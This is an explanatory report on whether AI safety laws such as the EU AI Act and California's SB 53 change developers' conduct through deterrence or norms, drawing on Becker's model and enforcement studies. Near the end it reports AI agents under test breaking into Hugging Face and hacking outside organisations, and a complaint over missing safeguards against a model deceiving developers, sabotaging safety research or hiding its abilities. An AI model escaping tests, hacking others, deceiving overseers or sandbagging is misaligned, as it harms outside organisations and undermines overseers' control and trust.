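# Whether AI safety rules work by deterrence or by shaping developers' norms

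## The two explanations, the rules in question and how to tell the explanations apart

AI safety rules are the laws, codes of practice and public pledges under which developers of advanced AI models assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and take steps against them. Governments in the United States, Europe and Asia have produced a number of these rules since 2023. The two main explanations of how such rules change a company's conduct are deterrence, in which the company complies because it fears a penalty, and norms, in which the rule changes what companies expect of one another and regard as acceptable, so that they comply even when punishment is unlikely. The difference matters for drafting because a state with small fines and few investigators will get little from its law if companies comply out of fear. If they comply because of shared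 expectations, the wording of the rule and the choice of early adopters may matter more than the fine.

### A framework published before the fines began

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Act requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they will test for and handle severe risks from their most capable models. That duty and the state's power to seek fines for neglecting it both began on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, published its framework with *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on 19 December 2025, before the state could have fined it for not having one. No other major AI company had yet set out its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's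 *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Fear of a fine would be enough to explain the timing. From 1 January, a large developer that failed to publish a framework could be fined up to $1 million. A framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the security of the model itself takes time to write and clear with lawyers, so it would be prudent to finish two weeks early.

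Reputation would explain it too. Being first brought Anthropic press coverage, and a developer that missed the deadline would have had to answer to customers and journalists as well as to the state. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, which the law firm Steptoe wrote for its clients, lists the loss of AI users' goodwill alongside state enforcement.

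Anthropic presents its support for the law as a matter of belief. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In the December post, Anthropic said that developers like itself should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks, and traced much of the framework to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy it has followed since 2023. This history is some evidence that belief matters, since a company moved only by fear of a fine has little reason to support the law that creates it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company that already spends money on disclosure gains when its rivals must do the same. Anthropic also argued in the post that the law keeps such commitments from being "abandoned quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". That remark describes an assurance problem, in which developers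 would take care if they could trust their rivals to do so too. A developer in that position can believe in a practice and still want a penalty to make its rivals follow it.

So a company could publish the same document out of fear, concern for its reputation or belief. Its stated reasons cannot show which motive it has, because a company acting from fear or for publicity would have good cause to publish the same words.

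### Terms

Deterrence means obeying a rule because the expected cost of detection and punishment exceeds the gain from breaking it. The expected penalty is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction a breach, multiplied by the size of the sanction:

expected penalty = probability of sanction × size of sanction

Suppose a developer sees a one-in-ten chance that California will pursue it for a breach and win the maximum fine of $1 million. The expected penalty is $100,000. If skipping a round of tests brings a release forward by a week, and that week is worth more than $100,000, the fine alone does not give the developer enough reason to run the tests. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which most of SB 53's duties begin, even a fine of $1 million that was sure to be imposed would be only 0.2 per cent of revenue. The cap applies to each violation, however,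 so fines can add up.

A social norm is a practice people follow because they believe that others in their group follow it and think they should. A safety team may test for biological risks because every comparable laboratory does so and because colleagues elsewhere would think badly of a release without such tests. If the team learned that rivals had dropped the tests and that nobody minded, the norm would no longer give it a reason to test. People who have internalised a norm follow it because they think it is right, so they would keep following it even if others stopped or nobody was watching. For a company, internalisation means that the people who make the decisions think the norm is right or have built it into routines, such as a release process that cannot go forward without a risk review.

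An expressive effect is a change in behaviour caused by what a law states or reveals, apart from its penalty. One passage in SB 53 could have this effect. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. An executive at a company without a framework learns from this finding that the company is an exception and that a legislature regards it as one. The executive might act on this without considering the fine.

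Reputational loss is hard to classify as either deterrence or the effect of norms. It is an informal sanction, imposed by customers, staff, investors, peers or the press rather than the state. A company that fears it weighs the chance and cost of exposure, much as it would with a fine. Yet the cost exists only because other people disapprove, based on their views of how developers ought to behave. Law can also trigger reputational loss, since a duty to publish gives journalists a document to compare with conduct, and customers learn from a lawsuit that something is wrong even if the fine is trivial. Counting such losses as deterrence would allow almost any effect of a norm to be attributed to fear, while counting them as norms would make a company that cares only about sales look principled. It is therefore better to report reputational loss separately, as an informal sanction, and to use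 "deterrence" without qualification only for penalties from the state.

### The rules

The European Union's AI Act reaches the widest group of developers. Its duties for general-purpose models, which have many different uses, bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets the threshold for a model that can generate language at 10^23 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. Providers of models above this threshold must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models above 10^25 operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Future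 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, notes that developers of models under a free and open-source licence need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, unless the model presents systemic risk.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model,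 which might cost the provider more than the fine. It prefers to start with technical talks with providers, which its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as "a first tool of choice".

The Act has an accompanying Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's requirements are binding, so xAI must show by other means that it meets those on transparency and copyright. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, according to the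 European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). It must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

California's SB 53 has a narrower target. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including the capabilities that would count as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The Act leaves the standards to the developer. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that a company chooses its own methods and is then bound to them. Each new model needs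 a public report with a summary of its risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Act also protects employees who disclose dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty.

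New York and Illinois built on the Californian model. The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on the New York State Senate website, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, in the same words as California's. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York therefore has a standing supervisor, but the state's attorney general still brings civil actions, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes.

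Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of these state laws to require large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, lists the framework provisions with the audits rather than with the larger group of provisions that start in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties on the same scale as New York's.

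Two sets of pledges, neither of which carries a penalty, came before all these laws. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test models inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company was to name the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to hold back a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

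| Rule | Main duties for the largest developers | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Published 10 July 2025 | European Commission, through the Act | None of its own |
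| California SB 53 | Framework, reports on new models, incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, incident reports, yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
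| White House commitments | Testing, security, public reporting | July 2023 | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | Framework with risk thresholds | May 2024; frameworks due February 2025 | None | None |

### Six observations that separate the explanations

A developer can produce the same document because it fears penalties, wants to protect its reputation or believes in the rule. Telling these motives apart therefore requires comparing conduct across rules, across developers and over time.

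If penalties deter developers, their effort to comply should depend on how large and likely the penalties are. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine in Europe several hundred times California's cap for one violation, so it should put more effort into its European duties, and more still when a regulator hires investigators. If developers are instead following a social norm, their effort should follow what comparable companies do and not change when a legislature changes the fine. The maximum penalty in California's SB 53 was cut from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was still in progress, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers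 who were preparing because they feared the penalties should have done less after these cuts.

Neither case cleanly separates the two explanations. The Californian amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident and excused false statements made in good faith, so if developers prepared less, their lighter duties could be the reason. Developers may also take a heavy fine as a sign that a legislature takes a risk seriously, in which case an expressive effect would grow with the fine too. And Anthropic describes its framework as serving SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so a fine that only the EU can impose might have influenced the document Californians read. SB 53 itself offers a better comparison. Developers above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue must publish reports on new models and disclose incidents, but the clause on civil penalties names only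 large developers, so deterrence gives the smaller ones little reason to comply. Few companies that size can afford a training run above the threshold, so the comparison may rest on a handful of cases.

The timing of changes in developers' conduct can help tell the two explanations apart. In its simplest form, deterrence predicts a change on the day fines become possible. An expressive effect should appear when the law passes, or even during debate on the bill, when developers first learn what legislators and rivals think acceptable. The year from August 2025 to August 2026, with European duties in force but no power to fine, seems well suited to this test.

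Early change is still ambiguous, because a company can act early in anticipation of enforcement. Risk assessments and security programmes take months to build, so a provider that waited until August 2026 to start would have been in breach on the first day of the Commission's new powers. The Commission's AI Office was already collecting information and holding talks with providers during the year without fines, so poor compliance then could have led to an investigation later. Providers that signed the Code early could also expect easier treatment afterwards. Even before a law exists, companies may behave well out of fear, hoping to persuade legislators not to regulate them.

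A developer that prepares only for enforcement has reason to start early on work that takes a long time, such as a testing programme, but not to start disclosing incidents months ahead, since an incident report takes little preparation. Early compliance with duties that take little preparation is therefore evidence for norms or reputation. A jump in effort on the day fines begin is good evidence for deterrence, but the absence of a jump proves little, because developers that fear fines may have complied already. New York and Illinois are now in the period before their laws start to apply in January 2027.

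*Does the practice spread to developers outside the rule's reach?* A fine cannot deter a company that the rule doesn't cover. If such companies adopt safety frameworks after a law passes, a norm is the more natural explanation, and the spread may become a norm cascade, in which each adopter makes the next more likely to adopt. Researchers could look at the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models were below California's computing threshold according to Singer and Phillips-Robins in October 2025. They could also look at smaller companies and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. But it is hard to find developers who are truly out of reach. The AI Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is based, and a small company that expects to grow may prepare for duties it will have in two years. Informal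 sanctions can also affect companies below a threshold, since a business customer that has read one supplier's framework can ask the next supplier for one.

*Does hidden conduct change as much as visible conduct?* Anyone can check whether a company has put its framework on its website, but hardly anyone outside the company can check how hard its staff tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, or whether a risk review ever delayed a release. Deterrence predicts improvement where detection is likely, so it predicts more improvement in visible conduct. Concern for reputation predicts an even larger gap. A social norm affects the conduct that peers can see, which may include a fair amount of what the public can't see, because researchers in the industry often change employers. Only internalisation predicts that hidden conduct will improve as much as visible conduct. The opposite extreme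 is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the documents and offices a rule calls for without changing its underlying conduct.

Rules that expose hidden conduct make this comparison clearer. When Illinois's auditors start work in 2028, a developer that had been secretly skimping on testing will be more likely to be caught, and deterrence predicts that its testing will improve at about that time. A developer that had internalised careful testing would have little to change. Researchers, like regulators, have trouble observing what developers do. Under SB 53, summaries of risk from internal use are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The first official figures on incidents and whistleblower reports, anonymised and in aggregate, are due only from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

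*Do developers do more than the minimum?* A company that complies only from fear should do just enough to avoid the penalty, perhaps with a margin for safety if the line is vague. A company that follows norms may do as much as its peers, and one that acts from conviction may do more. Under SB 53, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice are "encouraged, but not required", so making them goes beyond the minimum. But the Act also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which complicates this test because the Attorney General can enforce any ambitious promise the framework contains. A developer motivated by deterrence should therefore make modest, carefully worded promises. Anthropic keeps its framework for legal compliance separate from its older voluntary policy, which it says may go beyond what regulators require. The company may want to do more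 than the law demands, or its lawyers may equally want to keep the more demanding promises out of the enforceable text. The Act's ban on false statements about risk management would still apply to both documents.

*Does the change survive repeal?* If developers follow a practice only because of the penalty, they should gradually drop it once the penalty is gone. A social norm should outlast the law for as long as developers expect the practice of one another, and an internalised norm should last longer still. Conduct could also end up worse than before the law, which would point to crowding out, where a penalty or payment weakens the moral or social motive that was already producing the behaviour. The result can be hard to interpret because a company with a trained safety team and a working review process may keep both for years out of habit. No legislature has yet repealed any of the laws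 in the table. The nearest substitutes are provisions removed from a bill before passage, such as the outside audits in an earlier version of SB 53. A developer that commissioned such audits anyway would have done so without a Californian penalty to fear. Anthropic supports the law as a way to stop developers from quietly dropping their commitments, which implies that it does not expect the norm to hold unaided.

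## Deterrence: how expected penalties change a company's choices

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as an economic choice, which people make when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money elsewhere. Other theories of crime explained offending by biology, family upbringing or disenchantment with society. Becker meant his model to cover all violations of law, including tax evasion and white-collar offences, and researchers who study pollution and workplace safety have since applied it to companies.

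### The decision to comply

Suppose a company would gain an amount Y by breaking a rule. With probability p the state catches it and imposes a penalty that costs it f, which leaves Y − f. With probability 1 − p nothing happens and the company keeps Y. Becker weights the value of each outcome by its probability:

expected utility of the violation = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U is utility, the value the decision-maker places on a sum of money. A company that cares only about its average profit values every dollar equally, so the expression reduces to Y − p × f. Such a company breaks the rule if Y is larger than the expected penalty, p × f, and complies if Y is smaller.

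The fine is seldom the whole cost. As Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, point out, it can also bring bad publicity and sour a company's relations with the regulator. A company can suffer informal losses without any fine, for example when an employee talks to a newspaper, so these losses need a probability of their own. The company then complies if:

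gain from violating < (probability of sanction × penalty) + (probability of exposure × informal loss)

If the expected informal loss exceeds the gain, the company complies regardless of the fine. Beliefs can also affect the result, because Becker counts "psychic" income as part of the gain, Y. A manager who would be ashamed to skip a safety test gains less by skipping it. The model can therefore describe a company that follows norms as well as one that fears fines, so only a company's response to the state's penalty itself is evidence of deterrence.

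### Certainty and severity

For a company that values every dollar equally, doubling the probability of a penalty deters exactly as much as doubling its size. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 million both have an expected cost of $1 million. Someone who dislikes risk will fear the rare $100 million loss more, while someone who likes risk will fear it less. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that offenders respond more to the certainty of a penalty than to its severity. Becker showed that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk.

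Becker also observed that catching offenders is expensive, while fines cost society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. If offenders neither like nor dislike risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines on those few. A cap on fines rules this out. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, the expected penalty for one violation can't exceed $1 million, however many investigators the state hires.

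A company can read the maximum fine in a statute, but it has to estimate its chance of being penalised, mainly by watching what the regulator does. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, concludes that spending on monitoring may do more to deter AI companies than higher statutory penalties. It adds that a well-publicised case may matter more for its effect on other companies than for its effect on the defendant. The guide's claim that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity rests on a review of research on crime by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, so it may not hold for large companies.

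### Illustration: skipping a two-week evaluation

The figures in this illustration are invented, apart from the legal maximums. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion has promised in its safety framework to run a two-week evaluation before each release. Skipping it would bring a release forward by two weeks and earn an extra $20 million. Assume for now that nobody outside the government would react.

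Under SB 53, the developer could pay up to $1 million for breaking the promise in its framework. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum for a single violation, it would still gain $19 million. California's general law against unfair competition sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and at that maximum the state would have to prove 8,000 violations to cancel the gain. If skipping the evaluation also breached the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine would be 3 per cent of turnover, or $1.5 billion. The developer would then lose money on average by skipping the evaluation if the probability of that fine exceeded about 1.3 per cent ($20 million ÷ $1.5 billion).

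Other assumptions give very different answers. The table keeps the gain at $20 million and changes what happens to a developer that is caught.

| Consequence | Cost to the developer | Probability above which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 violations of SB 53, each at the maximum | $50 million | 40% |
| A court order that holds the model back for ten weeks, at $10 million a week | $100 million | 20% |
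| An EU fine at a tenth of the maximum | $150 million | 13.3% |
| Customers worth 1% of annual turnover leave | $500 million | 4% |
| Three months without European sales, if Europe provides a fifth of turnover | $2.5 billion | 0.8% |

The Californian result depends on how a court counts violations. Skipping the evaluation would be one violation, and a public report implying that the tests took place might be a second. To reach 50, the state would probably have to count by the day or by the user. The last two rows overstate the cost somewhat, because they count lost sales without subtracting what the developer saves by serving fewer customers. If only half of the European sales would have been profit, the threshold in the last row would double to 1.6 per cent, which is still low.

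The gain is the least certain number. Suppose that two weeks' lead over a rival were worth $200 million. The penalty for fifty violations in California would no longer deter the developer even if it were certain, and the maximum EU fine would need a probability of about 13 per cent to deter. The court order would work as well as before, because each week of delay would also cost the developer ten times as much. Orders that delay a model therefore have an advantage over capped fines when legislators do not know how much a developer gains by hurrying.

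### How companies differ from individuals

In Becker's model, the offender makes the decision, takes the gain and pays the penalty. In a company, these roles fall to different people. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but owe nothing more. A start-up with $30 million in assets can't pay a $100 million fine, so a one-in-ten chance of that fine costs its owners an expected $3 million, not $10 million. Raising the fine further would make no difference to them. Limited liability matters less for the largest developers, at least while fines stay at a few per cent of turnover.

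The manager who approves an early release may earn a bonus for it, while the shareholders bear the fine, perhaps years later. The fine deters the manager only if the company passes it on, by cutting the manager's pay or blocking a promotion. The law can also punish employees directly. Shimshack and Ward note that American mills pay the fines for excess water pollution, but an employee who deliberately falsifies a pollution report can go to prison.

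Some evidence suggests that managers and companies respond differently to regulation. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found that regulatory policy had more consistent effects on individuals than on companies, although very few studies covered individuals. They suggest that managers often know the regulators personally and risk a reprimand or dismissal if their part of the business fails to comply. By contrast, they compare a large organisation as a whole to an elephant that plods along without noticing its riders, an image borrowed from the economist Kenneth Boulding.

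Companies also break rules without anyone deciding to. How much a mill pollutes depends partly on how well it maintains its equipment and how closely its staff pay attention. Similarly, an AI developer might miss a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident because the engineers who noticed the problem didn't know about the deadline. A fine doesn't influence people who aren't thinking about it, but it can still reduce neglect by giving senior managers who are aware of the risk a reason to fund training and compliance staff beforehand.

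### Evidence on fines and inspections

Across many industries, the average effect of legal penalties on companies is small and uncertain. Simpson and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections and sanctions against corporate offending. Of the 25 average effects they summarized, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Punishment of companies had an average correlation of 0.083 with lower offending, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That average came from ten results from studies at a single point in time, and its plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 0.18. Combinations of several kinds of measures had a slightly higher average correlation of 0.114 across six company-level results, which was statistically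 significant.

Simpson and colleagues called their findings inconclusive. *What Works?*, a follow-up analysis by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), used 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only strategy that significantly deterred companies when used alone, and only in some types of study.

These averages are weak evidence against Becker's model. The model predicts no change in conduct when the expected penalty is below the gain, and the 2014 review notes that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and modest punishment. Enforcement can also look ineffective because regulators inspect more where they expect violations. When Shimshack and Ward left out their correction for this, more inspections appeared to go with more violations. But there is also a bias toward finding deterrence. Studies with weaker designs tended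 to find stronger effects, and Simpson and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent effect of prosecution may come from damage to the company's reputation.

A study of a single industry can deal with more of these problems. Shimshack and Ward followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges every month. Their data covered 23 state and federal jurisdictions and included 423 violations, 24 fines and 2,132 inspections. They compared each mill's record before and after regulators fined it or another mill in the same state. They also adjusted for regulators' tendency to inspect likely offenders.

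In the year after a mill was fined, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the one that was fined. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since managers who saw another mill pay a fine raised their estimate of their own risk. The reputation effect reduced the violation rate by about 64 per cent in the first year and 27 per cent in the second. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. The size of the fine had a modest effect, with a 10 per cent larger fine associated with a violation rate about 1 per cent lower.

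This is the best evidence here for fear of the state's penalties. It also fits the view that certainty matters more than severity, since a mill that sees a neighbour fined learns mainly about its own chance of being fined. But the fines were small. They averaged $48,000, and spreading all 24 over the 423 violations gives about $2,700 per violation. It is hard to believe that so small an expected cost was all that worried a large mill. Managers may have expected heavier fines for a second offence, and Shimshack and Ward allow that publicity may be part of the harm a fine does. Still, formal orders can also embarrass a mill and damage its relations with the regulator, and they had no effect, which suggests that the money mattered.

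The study's findings may not apply to industries that widely ignore the law. Little more than 2 per cent of mills were in violation in an average month, so the fines reduced a problem that was already small. The study also relied on data the mills supplied themselves. Shimshack and Ward found no signs that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, but they had no secret checks of the water to compare with the reports.

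Random selection gives a cleaner test of inspections. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that regulators had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a US House committee. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or company survival.

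Because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random, the inspections very probably caused the fall in injuries. Injuries are also a better measure than paperwork, since a company cannot reduce them by writing a policy. But the comparison does not show how much of the effect was deterrence. Managers may have feared a fine on the next visit, or an inspector may simply have pointed out a dangerous machine that nobody had noticed.

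### Evidence on publicity

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties passed a threshold, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. It told its staff about the threshold but not the public. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 was thus likely to appear in the local paper, while one with a penalty of $39,000 usually went unnoticed, although their violations were much alike. This made it possible to study publicity separately from the size of the fine, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the difference to estimate how publicity about one workplace affected others.

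After an OSHA press release about one workplace, violations fell by 73 per cent at others in the same sector within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). In other research, an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 per cent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. In the 2017 working version of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming*, the estimate was 40 or more, so the conversion is rough, but even the lower figure is large. The effect extended to workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, according to Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*. Serious accidents also fell.

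The fine cannot explain these results, because penalties just above and just below the threshold were almost the same. Publicity could still have worked by reminding managers that OSHA might visit them. Johnson tested this by comparing places with strong and weak unions, using the share of workers in unions in each county and whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. Compliance improved only where unions were strong. If managers had only been afraid of OSHA, it should have improved in both kinds of places. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers, who could use a bad press report to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

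Most of this effect therefore probably comes from informal sanctions. The state may still play a direct part, because a worker's complaint can trigger an OSHA inspection, and workers with a strong union may be readier to complain. The state also produced the information that workers used, since there would have been no violation to publicise without the inspection and the penalty. The study is best read as evidence that a regulator can set off informal sanctions that hurt employers far more than its fines do, provided that the information reaches someone with bargaining power.

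### Conditions for similar effects among AI developers

All these results come from industries in which an inspector or a measurement can establish a violation, such as a mill discharging more than its permit allows. But finding out whether an AI developer's internal safety practices match its public commitments takes whistleblowers, audits or investigations. Curl and Rozenshtein note that these methods cost more and catch fewer violations.

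Even a published document can be hard to verify. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in California and the EU that require developers to describe their training data. Outsiders with access only to the finished model have great difficulty checking such a description, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. They also cannot learn from the model whether people consented to the use of their data. A regulator may have to wait for a complaint from a data supplier or worker who knows that the description is false. The probability of a penalty for breaching such duties may therefore be close to zero, even when the fine is large.

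The evidence from mills and workplaces also comes from settings with regular inspections. The law required regulators to visit each large mill at least once a year. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 per cent of workplaces in 2016, but they still carried out 75,000 inspections, which gave them a steady supply of cases to publicise. SB 53 has no programme of routine visits and relies mainly on developers' own reports and on whistleblowers. Illinois's yearly audits will come closer to the conditions in these studies. The effect of a fine on other mills fell by more than half in the second year, so if AI developers respond the same way, one famous case will not deter them for long.

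The small number of AI developers could weaken or strengthen deterrence. A paper mill can learn a good deal from a fine on another mill in the same state because both use similar equipment and have the same regulator. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and they differ in their products, their finances and the promises in their frameworks, so a developer could easily decide that a rival's penalty had no bearing on its own conduct. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that small numbers also help enforcement, because a regulator has fewer companies to watch and each has a reputation to protect. Every large developer would also hear of a fine on any other within hours. Publicity might work without unions if skilled researchers, who can leave for a competitor, have the bargaining power that union members had in Johnson's study, but the study did not test this.

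A developer would learn from the size of a rival's fine as well as from the fact that the rival was fined. Mills that saw a neighbour pay $48,000 may have thought this was a lot compared with what they saved by neglecting their equipment. In the illustration above, rivals would learn from a $1 million fine that California was willing to sue, and also that the fine was a twentieth of what the developer had gained.

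## Enforcement of AI rules so far

By early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine under the EU's duties for general-purpose models or under California's SB 53. Developers could estimate their own risk only from letters, requests for information, subpoenas and one large lawsuit. Most of these concern one event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI changed much of its training and testing in the following months, and the order of events gives some indication of how far regulators were responsible for those changes.

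### The European Union

Large developers had to take a public position on the Code of Practice a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Most leading developers signed it in full, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Companies that sign the Code can expect easier supervision and some credit if the Commission sets a fine. Both benefits are worth more to a company that expects enforcement, so deterrence can explain why so many signed early. It explains less well why Google signed and Meta did not, because both have large European businesses and face the same maximum fine. The leading developers did not all share a norm of signing, either. Kaplan objected to the Code rather than to the Act, which binds Meta whether or not it signs, so Meta may have judged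 that it could comply more cheaply in its own way.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The unit responsible had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But the unit has few companies to watch. The Code has 21 full signatories, and only some train models that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The staff shortage is therefore more likely to limit how closely the unit can examine a model than how many companies it can question.

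The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office now expected providers to have worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models.

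Each request was titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to answer or gives a misleading answer. A truthful answer may also reveal a breach. In Becker's model, the requests and the new channels raise the probability of a sanction but not its size.

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. One of the two OpenAI models in the July attack was unreleased, but the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already OpenAI's flagship. The Commission could argue that a provider's duty to reduce the risks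 of a released model continues during new tests, but no court has ruled on this.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's law came much sooner. In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, called a system card, OpenAI described it as the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it could not rule this out, so it chose the rating as a precaution.

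The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, to protect against it deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the omission would breach state law.

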